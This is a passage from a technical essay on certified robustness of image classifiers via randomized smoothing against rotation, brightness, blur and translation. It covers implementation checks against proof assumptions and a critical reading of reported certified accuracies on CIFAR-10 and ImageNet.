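Faster estimation would help rotation most, because it requires a vote at every angle. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the network once on the clean picture instead of on thousands of noisy copies. They then approximate how pixel noise would change its output and draw random class probabilities from the resulting distribution. They report that this cuts the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi.

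Lin and colleagues' statistical bound applies to the approximate distribution, not to the network's actual votes on noisy copies, although they say that their method preserves the formal guarantee. Drawing more random samples does not reduce the approximation error. The calculation treats most of the network as linear near the clean image, which is reasonable only for small noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by a pixel distance of about 14. A worst-case certificate for a chain would need a separate bound on the approximation error at every tested angle.

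## Checking that the code meets the assumptions of the proof

A certificate holds for a real system only if its code performs the transformations that the proof describes. Image libraries often deviate slightly from these transformations because they clip values that are too bright, fill gaps at the edges, and round positions and pixel values. Any of these steps can break the rule that applying two transformations in sequence equals applying a single combined one, but a test on a few pixels usually exposes the problem.

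### Clipping

Most image software clips pixel values, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. Brightening a pixel at 0.9 by 0.3 gives 1.0 instead of 1.2, and darkening the result by 0.3 gives 0.7. Without clipping, the two changes would cancel and the pixel would return to 0.9.

Li and colleagues certify brightness and contrast changes without clipping, so their certificates do not cover an attacker who brightens an image beyond the valid pixel range and saves it as an ordinary file, which clips the values. If clipping lowers a tenth of the values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.2, the saved image is at an ℓ2 distance of 3.5 from the one in the proof. A classifier smoothed only over brightness has no pixel noise to cover that distance.

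Clipping is harmless as the last step before the base classifier, for the same reason that blackening the corners is harmless there. It is a problem when applied to the attacker's image or between two steps of the random chain. *core.py*, a third-party adaptation of the code that Li and colleagues released, handles this correctly. Its routine for rotation with brightness adds both kinds of noise in one line and passes the sum to the base classifier without clipping it.

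To cover clipped attacks, Li and colleagues suggest treating the two clipping limits as extra parameters of the transformation. This needs more work than they imply, because their definition requires the resolving function to be injective, and here it is not. If the attacker has already clipped at 1, for example, random upper limits of 1.5 and 2 both leave the picture unchanged.

The defender doesn't need smoothing to certify against brightness changes alone. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, so brightening the image and resaving it shifts every value by the same whole number of levels, except where values are clipped. A range of ±40% runs from −102 to 102 levels, so the defender can run the network on all 205 possible files. In a chain, clipped brightness can go on the grid of tested values, like a rotation angle, but this adds an axis to the grid.

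### Shifts and the edge of the picture

Li and colleagues call translation additive if a mirror image fills the gap that the shift leaves. A row of three pixels is enough to test this:

| Step | Mirror image fills the gap | Pixels wrap around |
|---|---|---|
| Original row | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Shift right by one | 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 |
| Shift left by one | 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |

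With mirroring, the 0.9 leaves the frame and does not come back. No single mirrored shift of the original gives 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, so the transformation is not even resolvable. The paper's claim is therefore wrong for finite images, and the certificates for translation and for the four-step chain depend on it. Two wrap-around shifts do equal one shift by their sum, but a certificate based on them covers only attackers who also wrap the image around.

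Anyone who uses the released code should run this test on its translation function to find out which rule it follows.

Testing every shift solves the problem with any filling. The largest ranges that Li and colleagues certify, 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet, contain 1,257 and 31,417 whole-pixel shifts. Running an unsmoothed network on all of them takes fewer classifications than one vote with 100,000 copies. For the four-step chain, the defender could test every shift and smooth over the other parameters. On ImageNet, that chain allows 317 shifts. With one vote per shift, at 238 seconds each, this would take about 21 hours per image.

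Fractional shifts also break the proof's assumption that two successive shifts equal a single shift by their sum. Li and colleagues draw random shifts from a continuous distribution and round them to whole pixels. Two shifts of 0.4 pixels both round to zero, but a single shift of 0.8 rounds to one. The shifts add only if the attacker moves the picture by whole pixels, because rounding then affects only the random part.

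Rounding can also take an attack past its stated limit. A shift of 3.51 pixels on each axis has a length of 4.96, but it rounds to 4 pixels on each axis, a length of 5.66, so the defender should apply the limit after rounding. A camera that moves by half a pixel produces a resampled picture, which requires a grid and an error bound, as rotation does.

### Blur

The rule that squared blur radii add holds for a continuous bell curve, but software samples the curve at whole-pixel distances and cuts it off after a few pixels. To test the code, one can take a black row with a single white pixel, blur it twice, and compare the result with one blur of the original row whose squared radius is the sum of the two squared radii.

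With a sampled curve, two blurs of squared radius 0.1 leave the neighbouring pixel at 0.013, while one blur of 0.2 leaves it at 0.071. The mismatch shrinks as the blur grows. Two blurs of 0.5 leave the white pixel itself at 0.405, and one blur of 1 leaves it at 0.399. But small blurs are common in the four-step chain on CIFAR-10. Its exponential noise has a mean of 1, so 18% of the random blurs have a squared radius below 0.2.

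Blurring an all-white image tests how the code handles borders. If the edges darken, the code pads the image with black, and brightening before the blur no longer gives the same result as brightening after it. Mirrored borders work for blur alone, because a mirrored image stays mirrored when blurred. In a chain that also includes translation, however, they prevent blur and translation from commuting near the edges.

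The defender can avoid these errors by blurring the image with a Fourier transform, scaling each frequency by exactly the factor used in the proof. Successive blurs then add exactly, with wrap-around borders. If the attacker uses a different blur program, the difference between the two results is a pixel distance, which the four-step certificate doesn't cover because it uses no pixel noise.

### Contrast and brightness settings

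Code that uses settings from Li and colleagues' tables must first convert them from the form (1 + c)x + b to the proof's form, e^k(x + b).

One pixel value is enough to check the conversion. With c = −0.4 and b = 0.4, a pixel at 0.5 should become 0.7. Using the same numbers in the other formula without conversion, as k = −0.4 and b = 0.4, gives 0.60. The converted values, k = −0.51 and b = 0.67, give 0.7.

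This mistake can produce false certificates. With a noise scale of 0.4 for both parameters, covering the full 40% range requires a p_A above 0.9988. A program that uses 0.4 as the limit for k would accept any p_A above 0.991, so it would certify an image with a p_A of 0.995 against contrast cuts that the proof does not cover.

The brightness limit is less of a problem. Converting b divides it by 1 + c, and the attacker's contrast change divides the spread of the brightness noise by the same factor, so the ratio of the two does not change. A program can therefore safely compare the tables' value of 0.4 with the original noise scale, as long as k has the right limits.

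The tables also describe the random noise in terms of c. If the code drew c itself from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.6, as on CIFAR-10, the factor 1 + c would be negative in about 5% of the copies and turn them into photographic negatives. The proof requires a Gaussian k and a factor of e^k, which is always positive.

### Saving the picture as a file

Saving a picture with 256 levels moves each value by up to half a level, or 0.00196. The typical error is 0.00113 per value. Over a whole picture, these errors add up to the following pixel distances:

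| Data | Values per image | Typical distance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

The extra pixel allowance of 0.05 in the certificate for rotation and brightness is smaller than all four distances. Blackening the corners of a CIFAR-10 picture again before classification lowers the typical distance to 0.053, which still exceeds the allowance.

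The defender can raise the allowance to the worst case, but this makes certification much harder. In the earlier example, with an interpolation error of 0.05 and a brightness range of 0.2, an allowance of 0.109 raises the total distance to 3.33 noise units. With 10,000 copies per angle, the vote can certify a distance of only about 3.0. Using about five times as many angles reduces the interpolation error to 0.01, which lowers the total to 2.58 and the required p_A to 0.995.

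Rounding uses less of the budget on ImageNet because Li and colleagues use ten times as much pixel noise there. The worst case is 1.5 noise units, compared with 2.2 on CIFAR-10.

### Units and return values

Errors can also arise where one part of a program calls another. Both certification routines in *core.py* take an input called "margin", the distance that the certificate must cover, but one compares it with a radius and the other with a squared radius.

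Suppose a program passes an interpolation error to the second routine without squaring it. An error below 1 makes the test too strict, since 0.05, for example, is used in place of 0.0025. An error above 1 makes the test too lenient. With an interpolation error of 1.2 and a radius of 1.16, the certificate should fail because the squared error, 1.44, exceeds the squared radius, 1.35, but it passes because the program compares 1.2 with 1.35.

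When the radius is too small, both routines can still return the predicted label with a negative remaining radius, so a program that reads only the label would count a failed certification as a success. The routines also repeat the statistical test after every batch at the same permitted error, so the calling program must divide that error among the tests beforehand.

Running the code on a classifier with a known answer can reveal such mistakes. One such classifier returns "bright" if the average pixel value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. An image with an average of 0.3 changes label at a brightness shift of exactly 0.2. With brightness noise of 0.4 and 100,000 copies, correct code should certify a shift of about 0.195, and the certified shift should exceed 0.2 at most once in a thousand runs.

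### Attacking the certified images

The next check is to attack the images that the program has certified. The random and stepwise attacks that Li and colleagues ran on undefended networks can also be used here. The stepwise attack tries changes to each transformation parameter because the gradient with respect to these parameters is hard to obtain. For the small extra pixel perturbation, Li and colleagues use a gradient that shows how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. When they attack a smoothed classifier, they average this gradient over 100 noisy copies of the image.

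If an attack within the certified range changes the label, either the code or the proof is probably wrong. Two innocent explanations are possible, and the tester should rule them out first:

- The attack may have exploited a small, unlucky vote. On CIFAR-10, the reported accuracy under one brightness attack rises from 87.0% with 50 starting points to 87.4% with 100, although extra attempts can't make a fixed classifier more robust. A larger vote on the attacked image settles the matter.
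- The certificate may be one of the at most 0.1% that fail by chance. Certifying the image again with new random copies makes this explanation very unlikely.

The tester must compare results image by image, because totals are weak evidence that the certificates hold. Li and colleagues take their certificates as verified because their certified accuracy never exceeds their empirical robust accuracy. For the four-step chain on ImageNet, they certify 164 of the 500 test images, and their strongest attack breaks 263. Those totals would be possible even if every certified image were among the broken ones.

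The attacks should also use the software that processes real pictures, including saving and reloading the file. Attacks that use the certificate's own transformation code can expose an error in the algebra, but they cannot show that real files are clipped or rounded differently than in that code.

Failed attacks prove nothing about untried values, so it is still necessary to read the code and test individual functions. Li and colleagues thank Adel Bibi, a co-author of *DeformRS*, for finding a bug in their initial implementation. They do not describe the bug, but it shows that even the people who wrote the proof can make mistakes in the code.

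### What a deployed system must add

Correct code alone does not make a system secure. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates can give users a false sense of security and lead them to drop other protections. A certificate shows how far a picture is from a change of label, but not whether its current label is right. Their example is similar to the earlier classifier that labels every picture "cat".

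An attacked picture can therefore have a certificate of its own. Suppose a system has certificates for brightness shifts of up to 0.2, and an attacker brightens a picture of a car by 0.5. If the classifier labels the brightened picture "truck" with a p_A of 0.95 under brightness noise of 0.2, the certified radius is 0.33, and the wrong label passes the same check as a right one would.

This objection does not undermine published certified accuracies, because researchers measure them on clean pictures with known labels. Cullen and colleagues also accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who is known to stay within the certified range. That range can be hard to enforce. A fixed camera mount can limit rotation, but a website that accepts uploads can't tell how far someone has already altered a picture.

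Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, who can search only outside the region where the label cannot change. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole network. Secrecy helps less against this attacker, who can compute the certificates independently.

Cullen and colleagues consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal for an operator, who could send pictures without one to a person for review. For rotation, even this requires a method that certifies the received picture, such as the reconstruction procedure of Fischer and colleagues. Certificates of this kind do not protect against an attacker who plants hidden behaviour during training or steals the model, so the operator needs separate defences against both.

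## Reading the certified accuracies reported on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Li and colleagues published certified accuracies for chains on both datasets in 2021. They drew 500 test images at random from each dataset and allowed each certificate a 0.1% chance of being wrong. In the table, the accuracy under attack is the lowest that any of their attacks produced.

| Chain | Dataset | Attack range | Benign | Under attack | Certified |
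|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast and brightness | CIFAR-10 | Both within 40% | 86.8% | 85.8% | 82.4% |
| Contrast and brightness | ImageNet | Both within 40% | 72.2% | 68.4% | 61.4% |
| Blur, translation, contrast and brightness | CIFAR-10 | Squared blur radius up to 1, shifts up to 5 pixels, contrast and brightness within 10% | 77.6% | 67.6% | 58.2% |
| Blur, translation, contrast and brightness | ImageNet | Squared blur radius up to 10, shifts up to 10 pixels, contrast and brightness within 20% | 61.6% | 47.4% | 32.8% |
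| Rotation, then brightness | CIFAR-10 | Within 10° and 10% | 83.0% | 76.0% | 70.2% |
| Rotation, then brightness | CIFAR-10 | Within 30° and 20% | 82.6% | 68.2% | 61.4% |
| Rotation, then brightness | ImageNet | Within 30° and 20% | 45.8% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| Scaling, then brightness | CIFAR-10 | Both within 30% | 79.6% | 66.8% | 54.2% |
| Scaling, then brightness | ImageNet | Both within 30% | 50.8% | 36.0% | 23.4% |

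Each chain has its own classifier, trained on that chain's changes, so the ImageNet figures of 61.4% for contrast and brightness and 26.8% for rotation and brightness come from different classifiers. The two figures for the four-step chain are less reliable than the others because they assume that successive mirrored shifts add up, which fails on finite images.

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures for the four-step chain are for different tasks. The ImageNet task has a wider range for contrast and brightness, but its 10-pixel shift is only 4% of the image width, while the 5-pixel shift on CIFAR-10 is 16%. Because the datasets also have different numbers of classes, a classifier that gives every image the same label has a certified accuracy of about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

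The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy of 23.4% on ImageNet is higher than the undefended network's 8.8% accuracy under the strongest attack on scaling and brightness. Against scaling alone, the undefended network does better, with 49.8% under attack compared with 36.4% for the smoothed classifier. Scaling by itself is a weak attack on ImageNet, so smoothing loses more accuracy than it saves in this case.

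### What each added step costs

The table shows certified accuracy as the attacker can apply more transformations in sequence. Rotation is limited to 30 degrees, and the brightness change after it to 20%. Scaling and the brightness change after it are each limited to 30%. The last row adds an arbitrary pixel perturbation of length 0.05.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, rotation | ImageNet, rotation | CIFAR-10, scaling | ImageNet, scaling |
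|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or scaling alone | 63.6% | 30.4% | 58.8% | 26.4% |
| With brightness | 61.4% | 26.8% | 54.2% | 23.4% |
| With brightness and a perturbation | 55.2% | 26.6% | 51.2% | 22.6% |

The training recipe is the same within each column, so the differences come mainly from the attack and the smoothing noise. Adding brightness lowers accuracy by 2.2 to 4.6 percentage points, far less than it does for an undefended network.

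The perturbation lowers accuracy by 6.2 points for rotation on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.2 points on ImageNet, because the amount of pixel noise differs. A perturbation of length 0.05 is one standard deviation of the noise for CIFAR-10 rotation, 0.42 standard deviations for CIFAR-10 scaling and 0.1 on ImageNet. The stronger noise on ImageNet had already lowered benign accuracy, so the small further loss doesn't mean that the ImageNet classifier resists perturbations better in general.

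When contrast and brightness changes are combined, most of the loss in certified accuracy comes from contrast. On ImageNet, with both ranges at 40%, certified accuracy is 70.0% for brightness alone, 63.6% for contrast alone and 61.4% for the two together.

### Accuracy lost before any attack

Certified accuracy can be low because the smoothed classifier labels fewer clean images correctly than an undefended network, or because it labels them correctly but fails to get certificates for them. The undefended networks label 88.6% of the CIFAR-10 images and 74.4% of the ImageNet images correctly, which makes it possible to separate the two causes.

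| Chain | CIFAR-10: loss in benign accuracy | CIFAR-10: gap between benign and certified | ImageNet: loss in benign accuracy | ImageNet: gap between benign and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast and brightness | 1.8 points | 4.4 points | 2.2 points | 10.8 points |
| Four-step chain | 11.0 | 19.4 | 12.8 | 28.8 |
| Rotation within 30°, then brightness | 6.0 | 21.2 | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Scaling, then brightness | 9.0 | 25.4 | 23.6 | 27.4 |

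For rotation with brightness, the gap between accuracy without an attack and certified accuracy is about the same on both datasets. Certified accuracy is so much lower on ImageNet mainly because the classifier loses 28.6 points of accuracy before any attack, a loss that affects all users.

Li and colleagues report no apparent loss of benign accuracy for resolvable transformations, which holds for brightness, contrast and translation but not for blur. Their classifiers for blur alone lose 12.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.2 on ImageNet, and those for the four-step chain, which includes blur, lose nearly as much.

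The gap between benign and certified accuracy also has two parts. On ImageNet, the gap is 19.0 points. Images misclassified under attacks that change rotation and brightness account for 9.0 points, and images that nobody has either broken or certified account for the other 10.0. A better proof could recover at most those 10.0 points, which would raise this classifier's certified accuracy to 36.8%, and going further would require a better classifier.

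### How the range and the computation change the figure

A certified accuracy applies to one attack range, and it can fall slowly or quickly beyond that range. Li and colleagues tested the same ImageNet classifiers on wider ranges:

| Chain | Original range | Wider | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, with brightness within 40% | 40%: 61.4% | 45%: 55.8% | 50%: 45.0% |
| Rotation, with brightness within 20% | 30°: 26.8% | 35°: 26.2% | 45°: 21.8% |
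| Scaling, with brightness within 30% | 30%: 23.4% | 40%: 18.4% | 50%: 11.6% |

For rotation up to 35 degrees, the results fit the paper's conclusion that there is no significant or immediate drop in certified accuracy. But widening the contrast range from 40% to 50% loses 82 of the 307 certified images, and widening the scaling range to 50% loses half of the certified images. Contrast with brightness holds up better on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy is 79.2% at a contrast range of 50% and 71.8% at 55%.

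Certified accuracy also depends on how much computation goes into the proof. For rotation within 10 degrees and brightness within 10% on CIFAR-10, the 70.2% in the first table comes from testing 556 angles, with 2,000 finer angles in each gap between them to bound the interpolation error. Using only 200 finer angles per gap lowers the certified accuracy to 42.0%. Keeping 2,000 per gap but testing only 56 angles lowers it to 1.2%.

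Only the bound on the interpolation error changes between these runs; the classifier and the attacker stay the same. Two papers may therefore report different certified accuracies for the same chain mostly because one let the program run longer.

### The margin of error from 500 images

With 500 test images, an accuracy near 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The 61.4% certified accuracy for rotation and brightness on CIFAR-10 is therefore compatible with a value between about 57% and 66% on the full population of such images. The 0.1% chance of error allowed for each certificate matters much less, since it would add at most 0.5 false certificates on average across the 500 images.

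If two methods are tested on separate samples of 500 images, their certified accuracies must differ by about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparisons on the same images can detect smaller differences. For example, adding brightness changes to rotation on CIFAR-10 lowers the number of certified images from 318 to 307, a drop of 2.2 points. If all 307 are among the original 318, the drop is real, because 11 images lost their certificates and none gained one. The published totals do not show whether the 307 are all among the 318.

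### Comparison with deterministic methods

Deterministic methods certify an ordinary network without random votes, so their certificates have no statistical error. DeepG (Balunović and colleagues, 2019) encloses all the transformed images between linear bounds and follows those bounds through the network. Interval analysis is simpler and tracks only the lowest and highest value of each number. Li and colleagues ran both methods on CIFAR-10.

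| Attack | Smoothing | DeepG | Interval analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation within 10° | 70.6% | 62.5% | 20.2% |
| Rotation within 30° | 63.6% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Scaling within 30% | 58.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Contrast and brightness | 82.4% (within 40%) | 0.0% (within 30%) | 0.0% (within 30%) |

The deterministic methods certify no images for the only chain in this table, even on the smaller range, because their bounds become so loose as they pass through the network that they no longer rule out a wrong label.

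DeepG's certified accuracy is competitive for small rotations but drops sharply for larger ones, which suggests its bounds loosen quickly as the range grows. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the proof method, because DeepG and interval analysis ran on the trained networks that came with DeepG's code, while smoothing used a 110-layer network trained for the purpose. Li and colleagues tuned DeepG to take about 1,000 seconds per image, more than their own method needed. They report no ImageNet results for DeepG because it was too slow and used too much memory.

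One comparison, for translation alone, uses the same trained networks with and without smoothing. Checking every permitted shift on the network without smoothing certifies 65.0% of the CIFAR-10 images and 43.2% of the ImageNet images, compared with 80.8% and 50.0% with smoothing. The figures without smoothing are exact, but those with smoothing depend on the faulty rule about mirrored shifts.

Some other entries in the comparison are upper limits, not measurements. For Semantify-NN, which adds the transformation to the network as an extra layer, the published result is the average angle it can certify. Li and colleagues convert this into the largest certified accuracy consistent with that average. For example, if the average is 15 degrees, at most half of the images can have a certified range of at least 30 degrees. The limit for rotation within 30 degrees on CIFAR-10 is 49.4%, and the true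 accuracy may be much lower.

### Comparison with General Lipschitz

*General Lipschitz*, from 2024, offers the closest comparison for a chain of changes. It covers the same contrast and brightness ranges with the same type of network, and it also reruns GSmooth and the method of Li and colleagues.

| Contrast and brightness within 40% | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| General Lipschitz | 85.5% | 62% |
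| GSmooth | 85.5% | 62% |
| Li and colleagues, rerun | 83.4% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues, original | 82.4% | 61.4% |

These differences are all within the margin of error for separate samples of 500 images, so the result is best read as a tie. The guarantees are not quite equal, though, because General Lipschitz estimates part of its certificate numerically. It also used 1,000 random copies per image instead of 100,000.

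The gap is much larger for brightness within 0.2 and shifts within 56 pixels on ImageNet, where *General Lipschitz* lists a certified accuracy of 46% for its own method and 2% for Li and colleagues' method. A tighter mathematical bound can't explain this gap, because both steps are additive and use Gaussian noise, so the standard radius is already the best possible.

The 46% is also hard to reconcile with the stated settings. If the shift noise of 30 pixels and the brightness noise of 0.4 are standard deviations, a shift of 56 pixels on both axes with the full brightness change is

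√((56√2/30)² + (0.2/0.4)²) = 2.69

noise units away. A unanimous vote of 1,000 copies can certify at most 2.46 units, so an exact calculation would certify no image over the whole range with either method. Perhaps the range or the noise has a different meaning in the code, or the numerical estimate is too generous. Until someone settles this, the 46% is weak evidence that General Lipschitz is better for this chain.

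For the four-step chain on ImageNet, *General Lipschitz* reports 20% certified accuracy, while Li and colleagues report 32.8% over a wider range for every step. Differences in the networks, the noise and the number of copies may explain much of this gap, and the problem with mirrored shifts may too.

General Lipschitz is the newest chain certificate in this comparison, so later methods may have improved on all of these figures.

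### High figures with a different guarantee

Alfarra and colleagues report the highest accuracy for any chain discussed here. They certify 91.28% of CIFAR-10 images and 43.6% of ImageNet images against a shear of up to 2% followed by a rotation within 2 degrees. DeepG certifies 54.2% on CIFAR-10 for the same chain and range.

This range is so small that, at its limit, a corner pixel of a CIFAR-10 image moves by only about one pixel. For a chain of rotation within 10 degrees, scaling within 20% and shifts of up to 5 pixels, the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 50.41%. No other method has a result for that chain to compare with this one.

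The guarantee of Alfarra and colleagues also doesn't cover files that the attacker has already rotated, while that of Li and colleagues does. The 91.82% certified accuracy that Alfarra and colleagues report for rotation within 10 degrees on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't show that their method is better than that of Li and colleagues, which reaches 70.6%. Alfarra and colleagues compare their result with a figure of 63.8% for that method, from before its 2021 publication.

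The paper also lists DeepG at 87.80% for this rotation range on CIFAR-10, while Li and colleagues give 62.5%. The 87.80% may be a copying error, because the same figure appears in the neighbouring column for rotations within 30 degrees on MNIST. If so, the lead over DeepG is 29 points, not the 4 points the paper claims.

Accuracies from CC-Cert belong in a separate table altogether, because its bound applies to randomly drawn parameters and not to an attacker's choice.

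Not every method called "smoothing" provides a certificate. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces random noise with computer-generated views of the same object from other angles and takes a majority vote over them. Under the strongest setting of a standard pixel attack, its radar image classifier keeps 94.18% accuracy with ten views, while the undefended network drops to 0%. The paper measures accuracy under four known attacks, so its results are comparable with the "under attack" column for Li and colleagues, not with certified accuracy.

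### Corruptions outside the certified chain

Li and colleagues also tested their four-step classifiers on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two public collections of corrupted test images. They used the most severe level of each of the 19 corruption types, which include snow, fog, motion blur and JPEG compression. No certificate covers these images, so the results are empirical. The results also reflect average performance, because the images are fixed and no attacker picks the most harmful corruption for each one.

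The comparison includes an undefended network and AugMix, a training method that mixes several altered versions of each image and was the leading defence on these datasets at the time. Li and colleagues' classifiers were trained on four of the 19 types of damage (brightness, contrast, Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise), so leaving those out gives a fairer test of unforeseen damage.

| Test | Undefended | AugMix | Smoothed for the four-step chain |
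|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, all 19 types | 53.9% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C, 15 types not seen in training | 56.6% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet-C, all 19 types | 18.3% | 25.7% | 21.9% |
| ImageNet-C, 15 types not seen in training | 18.0% | 26.3% | 22.0% |

Excluding the four familiar corruption types shrinks the lead over AugMix on CIFAR-10-C from 2.0 points to 0.6. The lead over the undefended network remains on both datasets, so training for the chain helps against some changes outside it.

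The averages combine very different results for individual corruptions. On ImageNet-C, the smoothed classifier labels 55.6% of coarsely pixelated pictures correctly, compared with 19.6% for the undefended network. It does worse than the undefended network on snow, fog and motion blur, and even on brightness, where it reaches 35.8% against 56.8%. Li and colleagues suspect that the most severe brightness and contrast changes are too strong, since people also struggle to recognise some of those pictures. The strength of the changes cannot fully explain the brightness result, because the undefended network labels more of the same pictures correctly.

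With the same smoothing noise, AugMix's certified accuracy against the chain is 0.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% on ImageNet, compared with 58.2% and 32.8% for the classifiers trained for the chain. A network can therefore classify images accurately under many kinds of corruption and still mislabel too many randomly perturbed copies of an image for its prediction to be certified.
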